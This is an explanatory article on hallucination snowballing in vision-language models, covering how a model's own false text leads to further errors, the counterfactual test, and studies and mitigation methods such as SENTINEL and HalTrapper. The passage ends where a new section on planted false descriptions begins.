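# Hallucination snowballing from a vision-language model's own generated text

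## What snowballing means and how it was first shown

Hallucination snowballing occurs when a false statement enters the input of a text-generating AI model and the model then makes further errors that it would not otherwise make. It matters particularly for vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. In a typical case, the model first describes an object that is not in the picture. For example, a user uploads a photo of an empty sofa and asks for a description, and the model writes that a dog is lying on the sofa. It then adds that the dog has a red collar. Two turns later, the user asks whether it would be safe to leave food in that room, and the model advises against it because of the dog. If the user had asked about animals in a new conversation with the same photo, the model might well have answered that there were none.

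A hallucination is a statement about an image that the image contradicts or does not support. An object hallucination names an object that is absent from the image. The usual explanations involve missing information, such as a fact absent from the training data or a detail lost by the image encoder. Snowballing needs a separate explanation because the model can answer correctly, and does so once its earlier false text is removed.

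### How the model's own words become input

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. To let it take in pictures, developers convert each picture into lists of the same length. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to do this in LLaVA, an early open vision-language model. A ready-made image encoder turns the picture into a grid of features, and one trainable matrix maps each feature into the space of the word representations. The resulting image tokens sit in the input beside the words of the question. Later designs are more elaborate but keep the same principle. In Qwen2.5-VL, a widely studied open model from Alibaba, the image patches enter the context "like the embedding of any other token", according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

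From there the model repeats one operation. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the input and computes again. Write v for the image, x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is then

p(y | v, x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | v, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and engineers call the procedure autoregressive generation. Every factor in the product is conditioned on the image, and every factor after the first is also conditioned on what the model has already written, with no mark to separate true words from false ones. The same holds across turns in a conversation, where Liu and colleagues condition on all earlier questions and answers. The history is all the text before the current answer, both the user's and the model's.

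Picking a token also discards information. Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.40 and "cushion" 0.35. Once the model picks "dog", the text no longer shows that "cushion" was almost as likely, though some trace may survive in the network's internal activations. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured something close to this in text-only models. At the start of a fabricated claim, the model's uncertainty rose, then fell by half within one token. Its disagreement with a stronger reference model took three to five tokens to fall by half, so the model was confident again while its predictions still diverged from the reference model's.

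Training gives a model little practice in coping with this. The model learns to predict each token of a text that somebody else wrote, and it always sees the correct earlier tokens, even where its own predictions were wrong. This method is called teacher forcing, and *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) still describes it as the standard way to train a vision-language model. For LLaVA, GPT-4 wrote 158,000 training samples from human captions and object coordinates, without seeing the images. When LLaVA trained on a multi-turn conversation, the earlier answers were therefore GPT-4's and mostly accurate. In such data, an earlier sentence that mentions a dog is strong evidence that the image contains one, so the model is right to learn to rely on it, but this reliance becomes a problem when the model has generated the earlier sentence itself.

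This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias, and researchers have disagreed for years about how much harm it does. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) puts bounds on the harm. If the average error per token is ε when the preceding text is correct, the total error over T tokens of the model's own writing lies between Tε, if mistakes never lead to more mistakes, and T²ε in the worst case. When GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continued Wikipedia passages, the total error grew faster than the length of the text. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, the total was about 61% above the lower bound.

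*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) describes an earlier experiment in which errors did not build up. Given prefixes of shuffled or random words, a language model drifted back to reasonable sentences instead of producing gibberish. But that kind of recovery concerns the form of the text, and a false sentence about a sofa can be well formed, so only a comparison with the image would reveal the error.

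### The counterfactual test

A snowballed error is one that a model makes after earlier false text but does not make without it. Testing for one requires running the same model twice on the same image and question, with the false text in the history only the first time. The error is snowballed if the model answers wrongly in the first run and correctly in the second. If both answers are wrong, the error has some other source.

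A repeated error is snowballed only if it disappears when the earlier text is removed. For example, an image encoder might represent a brown cushion much as it represents a dog, so the model writes "dog" in its description and later answers "yes" when the user asks whether there is a dog. The second error repeats the first but is not snowballed, because the encoder's representation of the cushion would have led the model to make it even with an empty history.

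Repetition can certainly come from the text. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers into the context of seven open text models on GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test, and more than 75% of the models' wrong choices matched a mistake already in the context. The experimenters drew those mistakes at random from the options, so the match does not simply reflect what each model would have picked anyway. However, a GPQA question has only three wrong options, so some matches will occur by chance, and more will as the context includes more of those options.

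Two errors with a common cause can also look like snowballing. A blurred corner of a photo may lead a model to invent a handbag and, a sentence later, a pair of shoes, but deleting the handbag from the text would not remove the shoes. Counting how often one error follows another therefore cannot distinguish snowballing from a shared cause. Chakrabarti found that in text answers from the Qwen3 family, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in a model with 8 billion parameters. He compared only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which controls for hard topics but works less well for a hard passage within one answer. His stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which he reweighted the model's next-token probabilities where they diverged sharply from those of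 a reference model. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74%, although the intervention changes how the model picks words and leaves the earlier false claims in place.

Deleting text also shortens the input, and models often do worse on longer inputs regardless of content. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by keeping the length fixed and varying the share of errors. They had text models maintain a running sum over many turns and filled the history with made-up past answers, a chosen share of them wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Very large models handled a long, error-free history almost perfectly but still got worse when it contained mistakes. For a conversation about an image, the matching control is to replace the false sentence with a true one of similar length.

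The false text can be self-generated, meaning the tested model wrote it, or planted, meaning a person or another model wrote it and the experimenter placed it in the history as if the tested model had said it. Planting lets the experimenter control exactly what is false and where it appears, but it cannot show how often the model would have produced such a falsehood unprompted.

An invented example shows how an earlier sentence can outweigh an image. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where zero means an even chance and a positive number means "yes" is more likely than "no". The image contributes −2 to the log-odds that a dog is present. With the image alone, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12, and the model answers "no". If an earlier sentence about a dog adds +4 while the image still contributes −2, the total is +2, the probability of "yes" rises to 0.88,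 and the model answers "yes". The table varies the image's contribution and keeps the sentence's at +4. No dog is present in any row.

| Image's contribution | "Yes" without the sentence | "Yes" with the sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Snowballed error |
| −5 | 0.01 | 0.27 | Correct in both runs |
| +1 | 0.73 | 0.99 | Wrong in both runs, so not snowballed |

Simple addition is an assumption here, and a real network may not combine image and text this way. Bayes' rule adds prior odds and evidence on the log scale, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses it to model how text models respond to examples in their context.

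The +4 in the example is odd because a sentence that the model derived from the photo adds no information about the room beyond what the photo contains, so in principle its weight should be close to zero. A caption by a person who saw the room deserves weight because it is a second source of evidence. The model's own text can still be useful when it records the steps of a calculation too long to do at once, even though those steps add no new observation. Ideally, a model would discount its earlier guesses and keep its earlier arithmetic, but teacher forcing does not teach it to distinguish the two.

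### The study that named the effect

The term comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), a study that used no images. It tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024 added Meta's open model LLaMA2-70B-chat. Others have since applied the same test to image captions and to dialogues that begin with a false description. *MM-Snowball* (2026) uses the term for multi-turn conversations about images.

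The researchers built three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and it always was. Another asked whether any US senator had ever represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. The third listed twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asked whether a series of them led from one city to another, and none did. Because the correct answer is the same throughout each set, a model that gets a question wrong has to back up its answer with a specific claim, such as a factorisation, a senator's name or a flight, which a researcher can check separately.

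GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 98.40%, before writing any reasoning. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, does a limited amount of computation per token. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that it cannot solve primality and route-finding problems in a single step when the inputs are large enough. The first token is therefore often little better than a guess, and the model then has to base its explanation on it.

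When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly answered "No" and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.) The initial "No" is an ordinary mistake. The false factorisation that follows is a snowballed error, because GPT-4 rejected 13 as a factor of 9677 in a separate session.

| Model | Wrong answers, direct question | False claims recognised in a fresh session | Wrong answers, "step by step" |
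|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (spring 2023) | 60.1% | 67.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4 (spring 2023) | 83.4% | 87.0% | 3.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 66.7% | 93.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2024) | 88.6% | 90.7% | not reported |
| GPT-4 (March 2024) | 75.9% | 93.4% | not reported |

These figures are averages over the three sets, which differ a good deal. GPT-3.5 recognised the error in 96.6% of its false flight routes but in only 36.9% of its false factorisations. A lack of knowledge is enough to explain the remaining false factorisations, and the researchers did not count them as snowballed.

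The fresh-session check is less strict than the counterfactual test. It removes the false "No", but it also replaces a hard question ("Is 9677 prime?") with an easier one ("Is 9677 divisible by 13?"). The decisive claim is always false, so the correct reply is always "no", which raises the score of any model that tends to answer "no". Neither point overturns the result, since GPT-4 judged divisibility by 13 correctly when asked directly but still wrote the false product. However, the percentages measure how many false claims a model can recognise, and a test that kept the question the same might give different percentages.

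When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to each question so that the models would reason before answering, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes, and both answered the senator questions without error. LLaMA2 did not improve. Snowballing still occurred with this prompt, and 55 of GPT-4's 58 wrong answers relied on a claim that it rejected in a fresh session. In one case, GPT-3.5 wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, then based its next step on the nonexistent flight. Even with the prompt, composite questions, which combined three of the original problems, brought error rates back up to 60.2% for GPT-3.5 and 56.9% for GPT-4.

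Changing how the model picks tokens did not reduce errors overall. Sampling more randomly left the results about the same. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations at once, so it could in theory abandon a bad start. It lowered LLaMA2's errors on questions about primes but raised them on questions about senators, leaving the average unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues attributed snowballing to exposure bias. The published text on which models train seldom includes writers' revisions, so it contains few examples of a writer retracting a mistake. The researchers suggested fine-tuning on texts that contain a wrong solution, an admission such as "Sorry, that was incorrect", and then the right solution. They called this backtracking.

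### What later work found

The models in that study are now outdated, and prime numbers are no longer hard for the leading systems. Later work has offered several answers to the study's questions about how snowballing happens and how to remedy it.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, removed the main weakness of the fresh-session check by holding the error fixed. He placed the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the mistake was in the model's reply than when it was in the user's message. The models could fix the error but mostly did not when it appeared in their own reply. However, these mistakes were planted. When errors that models had made on their own were presented as coming from outside, the models caught only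 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Many natural errors may therefore be real gaps in knowledge, or at least harder to spot than planted ones, so planted-text results may not be good estimates of how often snowballing happens in ordinary use.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers from three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and kept those that the same model contradicted when asked a separate factual question. When the model continued writing after its wrong answer, it retracted the answer in at most about a quarter of cases, and in as few as 1.5% for one model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues had supposed that models write false justifications to stay consistent with their earlier text. Yang and Jia examined the mechanism more closely by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations, to separate true statements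 from false ones. Right after a model had written its own wrong answer, the probe often classified that answer as true. The probe's output was better at predicting whether the model would retract the answer than whether the answer was correct. When Yang and Jia pushed the activations towards "false", the models retracted more than 70% of the time. The false answer therefore seems to change the model's internal assessment as well as the text that follows.

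Studies support backtracking but disagree about how much training it takes. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models from scratch on synthetic maths problems and found that mistakes followed immediately by corrections made better training data than the same amount of flawless text. Adding the skill later with light fine-tuning did not work. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also found fine-tuning on correction examples insufficient, because the models learned to make few changes to their first answer. Tsui, by contrast, found that light fine-tuning on 5,306 correction examples cut the gap he measured by 76%, and that appending "Wait" to the erroneous text cut it by 89% with no training. A plausible explanation is that his models had already seen corrections in ordinary web text and needed only a prompt to produce them, whereas a model trained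 only on flawless synthetic problems had never seen any.

Since then, developers have trained models to write long chains of thought before a final answer, and these often contain a "Wait" of their own. Whether this prevents snowballing depends on the task. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment, Qwen3 models with this reasoning switched on kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave reasoning models a failed solution to a problem and told them to verify it before solving the problem afresh. Most open models lost 10 to 20 points on competition maths. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% on one set, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both strong models at the time, hardly moved on it and lost about four to six points on another. Labelling the draft as wrong did not restore the lost accuracy. The two results are compatible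 because the Qwen3 models worked out each sum again without looking back at their earlier answers, whereas the models in the maths test had to read the faulty draft closely.

A vision-language model's own reasoning can be the false text that leads it to a wrong answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) stopped Qwen2.5-VL-7B at several points in its chain of thought and measured which answer option was ahead. In 33.8% of its wrong answers, the wrong option had taken a lasting lead by the halfway point. Before any reasoning, the correct option was slightly ahead, at 0.285 against 0.268, but a quarter of the way through, the order had reversed, and it stayed reversed. The image and question alone slightly favoured the right answer, and the model's own text shifted it to the wrong one, which comes close to the counterfactual test of removing that text. *TuringSpace* (2026) reports even more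 persistent errors in interactive visual puzzles. The model formed a wrong reading of the screen in the first steps and switched to the correct one in only 6.5% of attempts, nearly always after the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved. However, the study has no run that deletes the early reasoning, so some of those errors may not be snowballing. The screen looked the same at every step, and the model may have misread it each time.

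## Inside one caption, from the first false object to the next

The model itself generates every false statement in an ordinary caption, so captions are a natural place to look for snowballing. But the counterfactual test is hard to run on a caption because there is no fixed question. Removing a false object from the second sentence may change what the third sentence is about, as well as whether it is true.

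### Why false objects come late

False objects tend to appear towards the end of a caption. *IKOD* (2025) reports this for all eight models it compared, using captions of 500 photographs from COCO, a public collection in which people have labelled everyday objects. False objects came 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later than real ones, or about 5 to 22 words later in a 100-word caption.

Snowballing would produce this pattern, since a snowballed error needs some false text before it. But the pattern would also appear if models left the hard parts until last. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* that objects mentioned later in a caption tend to be smaller. They used captions of 500 images from Visual Genome, a collection with denser labels than COCO. For example, a model describes the man in the foreground,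 then the table, then whatever is on the shelf behind him. It would probably make more mistakes about the shelf even if it wrote each sentence without seeing the earlier ones.

The measurement also exaggerates late errors. Most counts of false objects rely on CHAIR, a 2018 procedure that picks out the object words in a caption and marks as false any object missing from the human labels and reference captions. Feng and colleagues checked the objects that CHAIR had flagged in LLaVA-1.5's captions of 500 COCO images and judged more than 55% of the flags unjustified. Some came from crude word matching, such as finding an orange in "orange juice" or a car in a sentence saying there were no cars. Others were for things that were in the picture but not in the labels, such as a laptop's keyboard or a small traffic light. Both mistakes are more common in detailed text, which comes late in the caption,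 so the size of the delay is uncertain, although the delay appears in every model.

### First errors and repeat errors

One way to look for snowballing is to separate the first false object in a caption from those that follow it. Deng, Chen and Hooi (2024), in *Seeing is Believing*, did this by sentence, with two ratios. The hallucination ratio for sentence i is

R(i) = (captions whose i-th sentence names a false object) / (captions with at least i sentences)

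The first-time hallucination ratio counts only captions in which all the earlier sentences were free of false objects:

R_first(i) = (captions whose first false object is in sentence i) / (captions with at least i sentences)

They computed both ratios for three open models, InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA-1.5, on 1,000 images from COCO and 1,000 from NoCaps, a set chosen to include objects that COCO lacks. The hallucination ratio rose from sentence to sentence in all three models. The first-time ratio was also higher in later sentences, and earlier false objects cannot be responsible for that. Deng and colleagues concluded that the spread of earlier errors is not the only cause of the increase, and suggested that the image may lose influence as the text grows.

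Their conclusion is better supported than it looks, because both ratios share a denominator that includes captions already containing an error. Suppose an error-free caption always has a 20% chance of going wrong in its next sentence. R_first is then 20% for the first sentence, 16% for the second and 12.8% for the third, because fewer error-free captions are left. Since R_first falls when the risk is constant, a steady or rising R_first means that the risk for error-free captions is rising.

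The gap between R and R_first is the share of captions in which sentence i is false and some earlier sentence was false too. It does not measure the amount of snowballing, because it can be large even when no sentence influences any other. For example, in an invented set of captions, half describe easy images and half describe hard ones. Each sentence has a 5% chance of naming a false object if the image is easy and a 50% chance if it is hard, whatever the earlier sentences say.

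| Sentence | R | R_first | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 27.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 27.5% | 14.9% | 12.6 |
| 3 | 27.5% | 8.5% | 19.0 |

In this example, the second sentence is false in 46% of captions whose first sentence was false and in 21% of the others. The whole difference comes from the mix of images in each group. The two ratios can show that late errors arise without earlier ones, but finding out whether earlier errors cause more of them requires an experiment that changes the earlier text.

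### Changing one sentence

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, ran such an experiment on 300 COCO images. The model wrote its first sentence as usual. For the second, it sampled five candidates, each ending at the first full stop. A parser listed the objects in every candidate, and Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for objects named in a text prompt, checked whether those objects were in the image. The experimenters kept a candidate with no false objects and let the model continue from it.

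The later sentences named fewer false objects and more real ones than those in ordinary greedy captions. The result was similar when the experimenters replaced only the third sentence. Peng and colleagues plot both reductions and call them significant, but they don't give numbers for either in the text.

This experiment is the closest to the counterfactual test within a single caption. It keeps the image and the model the same and replaces a possibly false sentence with a clean one, so the caption does not simply become shorter. However, it does not hold the topic fixed. If it replaces "A handbag lies on the bench beside him" with "The man is wearing a blue shirt", the next sentence may well also describe the man, whose clothes are easy to see. Some of the improvement could come from this change of subject rather than from removing the handbag. Swapping the handbag for an object that is in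 the image, in an otherwise identical sentence, would settle this.

Peng and colleagues also filtered every sentence in this way. On Object HalBench, a test in which models describe 300 COCO images in detail, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with at least one false object fell from 52.7% to 33.5%, and the share of object mentions that were false fell from 27.9% to 17.6%. These figures are weak evidence about snowballing because they combine the false objects the filter removes directly from every sentence with any later errors this prevents. The same applies to the decoding method of Deng and colleagues, which keeps the candidate sentences that best match the image according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. This method cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's COCO captions with a false object from 44.7% to 29.7%.

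In a cruder intervention, Feng and colleagues masked the first sentence of a caption while LLaVA-1.5 was writing the number of people in the scene. The most likely number was "five" with the sentence visible and "four" with it hidden. They attributed the difference to earlier words such as "several". This is a single example, and "several" is vague rather than false, so it shows that earlier text can change a later count but not that one falsehood leads to another.

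Feng and colleagues then built a captioning method around the idea. The model writes separate facts in parallel, so that none can influence another, and then merges them into one description. If earlier sentences caused a large share of the errors, facts written separately should be clearly more accurate. But the accuracy score, which measures how well parts of the caption match regions of the image, barely changed, rising from 28.31 to 28.40 for LLaVA-1.5 and falling from 25.84 to 25.69 for MiniGPT-4. The captions covered slightly more of each image. This is only weak evidence against snowballing, because the score differs little among all the methods they compared and the merging step puts the facts back into one context.

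### Training on the first false object

Drawing five candidates for every sentence makes captioning slow. Peng and colleagues therefore moved the same check into training, in a method called SENTINEL. It uses about 4,000 Visual Genome images without their labels and builds its training data as follows:

1. The model receives the image v, the prompt q and the context c, which is the caption so far and is empty at the start. It draws several candidates for the next sentence.
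2. A parser lists the objects in each candidate, and two detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, look for them in the image. An object counts as real if both detectors find it and as false if neither does. If they disagree, the method ignores the object.
3. A candidate with only real objects becomes the preferred sentence, y⁺, and one with a false object becomes the rejected sentence, y⁻. Where possible, y⁺ also mentions something already in the context.
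4. The method appends y⁺ to the context and goes back to the first step until the caption ends.

Because only clean sentences enter the context, each pair represents a moment at which a first false object could appear. The model then trains on these pairs with a variant of direct preference optimisation, a technique that makes preferred text more likely and rejected text less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. For one pair, the loss is

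L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | v, q, c) / π₀(y⁺ | v, q, c) ) − log( π(y⁻ | v, q, c) / π₀(y⁻ | v, q, c) ) ] )

π is the model in training, and π₀ is the frozen copy. σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, scales the difference. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from y⁻ to y⁺. Both sentences follow the same context, which adds nothing to the loss, so the model learns only from the choice between the two sentences.

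After one pass over 8,600 pairs, 4.3% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions on Object HalBench contained a false object, down from 52.7%. The rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, fell from 15.0% to 4.7%. Scores on general tests of visual question answering stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Peng and colleagues also varied the context that preceded each training pair. The figures are for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

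| Context during training | Captions with a false object |
|---|---|
| No training | 52.7% |
| Sentences with false objects | 14.3% |
| The model's ordinary greedy sentences | 8.6% |
| Clean sentences only | 4.3% |

They take this as support for stepping in at the first false object. The result is consistent with snowballing, but it may simply reflect that training on clean contexts resembles the test more closely. Each test caption starts from an empty context, and a model that now makes few errors will mostly continue from clean text. The test also doesn't show what the trained model does after it writes a false sentence. Pairs with a false context are the ones that could teach it to recover, much as Zhang and colleagues proposed with backtracking. Measuring recovery would require starting the test captions with a false sentence.

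### Objects a model names and then denies

A model often does better when an experimenter removes its earlier text and asks about the object directly, as we would expect if that text causes the model's errors. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a caption of a living room in which the model named a potted plant and a dining table, neither of which was there. When the same model was given the image again without the caption and asked "Is there a potted plant in the image?", it answered "No". It also denied that there was a dining table.

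Han and colleagues checked by hand how reliable such answers are, using 100 short yes/no questions for each of two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The questions were based on claims from the models' own detailed answers. LLaVA-1.5 was right 94% of the time when it denied that an object existed and 97% of the time when it confirmed one. Its denials were less reliable for attributes such as colour (80%) and for relations between objects (77%).

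Of the objects the model denied, 94% were really absent. The figure that matters for snowballing is the share of false objects that the model denies. The 94%, together with the 97% of confirmations that were right, allows a rough estimate of it. About a quarter of the objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions on Object HalBench are false. If that proportion held here, the model would deny roughly nine in ten of its own false objects. The estimate is fragile because there were so few questions. If confirmations were right 90% of the time instead of 97%, it would drop to about two-thirds. Either way, the model can reject many of the objects it invents.

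If a model denies a false object when asked about it without the caption, that object was not necessarily a snowballed error. The model may deny the first false object in a caption as readily as the fourth, even though no false object came before the first. Removing the caption also changes the task from open description to a yes/no question, which may be enough to explain the better answer.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes an experiment in which captioning and yes/no questions gave different results even with almost no earlier text. The experimenters took 108 COCO photographs and added a pattern representing an absent object to the model's internal activations. They then asked the model for a one-sentence caption or asked whether the object was present. Without the added pattern, the model wrongly answered "yes" for 7% of the photographs. With it, the rate was 12 to 19%, but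 patterns for unrelated objects and random patterns had similar effects, so the rise did not depend on the particular object. No captions mentioned the absent object without the pattern, but 42% did when the experimenters added a strong version of it during the answer, and 87% did when they added a visual version to the image tokens. A one-sentence caption has no earlier sentence to build on, so something about open description makes it easier for a false object to appear.

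Asking the same short question with the false caption left in the history would keep the task fixed, as the counterfactual test requires.

Han and colleagues used the inconsistency for training rather than diagnosis. The model writes three captions of an image, answers a short question about each object in them, and learns to prefer captions with fewer objects that it then denies are there. This cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of Object HalBench captions with a false object from 53.6% to 4.7%, nearly as low as with SENTINEL. The method compares whole captions and ignores which false object came first. It used over five times as many pairs as SENTINEL, and when Peng and colleagues used equal numbers of pairs, training on whole captions gave a rate of 10.1%, against 4.3% for single sentences. Still, a model can reach a very low error rate without special treatment of the first error, so SENTINEL's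 final score alone is not evidence that first errors cause the rest.

### When there is little left to describe

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, offer an explanation that does not require any earlier error. They argue that a long answer has to be coherent, staying consistent with the text so far without repeating it, and complete, covering the image thoroughly and reading like a finished description. A model describing a kitchen can do both while it still has a stove, a table and two people to mention. Once it has named everything it recognises, it still has to add something new that suits a kitchen, so it may mention a bottle that isn't in the image. On this account, even a true sentence brings the model closer to its next false object, because it leaves fewer real objects to mention.

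Their evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4, mostly on 500 COCO images. They track where each object appears with a position score, PoScore, which an earlier study had introduced:

PoScore = (position of the object in the answer) / (length of the answer)

The score gives an object's position in the answer, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. False objects normally score high, meaning they appear late. If length alone explained this, they should still appear late when the image or the prompt changes. Zheng and colleagues tested both changes.

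In the first test, they cropped 50 images to a central square with about a third of the original area and relabelled the remaining objects by hand. With less to describe, the models named false objects earlier. In the second test, they left the image unchanged and put two sentences describing it into the prompt, followed by a request for other details. False objects again appeared earlier. In a further comparison with zero, one or two such sentences, false objects appeared earlier with each sentence added. Filler kept every version of the prompt at four sentences, so a longer prompt cannot explain the shift.

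Of these results, the enriched prompt matters most for snowballing, because the added sentences described real objects and still changed where false objects appeared. Researchers who compare a planted false description with no description could therefore mistake this general effect of added text for snowballing. This is another reason to use a true description as the control.

However, a lower PoScore means that false objects appear earlier in a caption, not that there are more of them. Suppose a 100-word caption names its only false object at word 80, for a PoScore of 0.8. If the prompt already covers what the first 40 words would have said, the model may skip them and write only the remaining 60, which puts the same false object at word 40. The score falls to 0.67, although the model has made the same error. The shift shows that false objects follow once the obvious content has been covered,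 as Zheng and colleagues claim, but it does not show that true text creates additional false objects.

Zheng and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens, including those of the image. They mapped the weights over the image for each object in a caption, then compared the maps using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same shape. Pairs of real objects had low similarity because each map concentrates on its own object. Pairs of false objects had more similar maps, with the weight spread thinly over the image. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model divides its attention between regions it has already described and new ones, and so focuses on neither. But an absent object has no region to focus on, whatever led the model to name it, so the same maps could appear if an earlier false sentence had prompted the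 word.

In another test, they captioned each image with five different prompts and counted how often the same false object returned. On average, 70% of false mentions involved an object that appeared under at least two prompts, which suggests that the image itself makes certain false objects likely. This figure counts an object once for every prompt under which it appears, so objects that return often weigh more. If each different false object were counted only once per image, roughly half to two-thirds would have appeared under only one prompt. Missing labels may also inflate the recurrence. If the annotators overlooked a real traffic light, a model that detects it will mention it under every prompt, and each mention will count as false.

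### How HalTrapper uses the account

Zheng and colleagues based HalTrapper on their explanation. It is a training-free method that changes how the model generates text but not its weights. It induces the model to mention false objects, uses them to identify suspicious words, and makes the model less likely to generate those words.

In one part of its method, HalTrapper lets the model finish its caption, removes the end marker and adds the words "There is also". The model then has to name another object when it has presumably run out of objects to name, so the one it adds is likely to be false. HalTrapper compares the added object's attention map with the map of each object in the original caption and flags the original objects whose maps are very similar to it.

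The other part prompts the model to imagine an object outside the frame in each of eight directions and give a reason based on what the image shows. An object gains a point each time the model imagines it and loses a point each time the model cites it as visible. Objects with a high enough total join the list of suspects.

HalTrapper then generates a new caption by running the model twice at each step, once normally and once with the list of suspects inserted after the image. It combines the logits, the raw scores that the model gives to candidate tokens before turning them into probabilities:

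adjusted logit = (1 + α) × (logit without the list) − α × (logit with the list)

Suppose α = 1, as in their experiments, and "chair", which is on the list, has a logit of 2 without the list and 5 with it. Its adjusted logit is 4 − 5 = −1. A word such as "window", with a logit of 1.5 in both runs, stays at 1.5 and now ranks above "chair". The adjustment lowers a word's logit by as much as the list raised it.

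Similar attention was a fairly good sign of a false object. In LLaVA-1.5, a randomly chosen false object had a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen real one 82% of the time. Position in the caption alone identified the false object 71% of the time, and the share of attention that went to the image did so 45% of the time, no better than guessing (50%). With greedy decoding, HalTrapper reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a false object from 52.2% to 41.6%. The captions were as long as before and named almost as many of the real objects, so the reduction did not come from saying less. On a separate test with fuller labels, the share for the newer Qwen2-VL fell only from 50.3% to 46.1%.

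Zheng and colleagues regard this as confirmation of their account, but it also relies on the premise of snowballing. The subtraction works only if object names in the text make the model more likely to name those objects later, even though they are not in the image. HalTrapper deliberately creates that effect in one run and subtracts it from the other.

### Which results separate the two explanations

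| Result | If false text leads to more false text | If the model runs out of things it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| False objects come late | Expected | Expected |
| First false objects also tend to come late | Unexplained | Expected |
| A cropped image brings false objects forward | Unexplained | Expected |
| True sentences in the prompt bring them forward | Unexplained | Expected |
| A clean second sentence reduces later false objects | Expected | Unexpected |
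| False objects have similar attention maps | Compatible | Compatible |
| The same false objects return under other prompts | Compatible | Expected |

Snowballing cannot explain a caption's first false object, because it needs an earlier error to start from. A plausible source of that first error is that the model runs out of content it can recognise, and the first-time ratios and the enriched prompts both support this explanation. Recurrence across prompts is weaker evidence for it, because snowballing could also make later errors recur. If the image reliably leads the model to invent a dining table, mentioning the table could lead it to invent the same chairs each time.

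The clean-sentence experiment suggests otherwise. A clean sentence usually describes something real, which leaves the model with less to describe. If only that mattered, the following sentences should contain at least as many false objects as before, but Peng and colleagues found fewer, along with more real ones. Zheng and colleagues could reply that their account also includes coherence. Once the model has described an invented handbag, it may have to invent more to stay consistent with a scene that contains one. Snowballing would then be part of their explanation instead of an alternative to it.

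Both effects probably occur, with exhaustion causing many of the first errors and earlier errors adding to the later ones. How much they add is still unclear, because the only experiment that tests this directly also let the topic change. A better experiment would stop a caption after its first sentence, add either "There is a handbag on the bench" or "There is a newspaper on the bench", where only the newspaper is real, and let the model continue. Both sentences add one new object and keep the model on the same subject, so any extra false objects in the handbag version would be due to the falsehood itself.

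## A planted false description and one follow-up question

The counterfactual test is easier to run in a conversation than in a caption, because an experimenter can ask the same question with and without the earlier text. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a large test on this principle, MMHalSnowball, in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*. They illustrate the danger with a visually impaired user at a pedestrian crossing. The model wrongly describes the pedestrian light as green. When the user asks whether it is safe to cross, the model answers yes. Given the same photo and question in a new conversation, it reports a red figure and advises against crossing.

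### A pilot with the models' own mistakes

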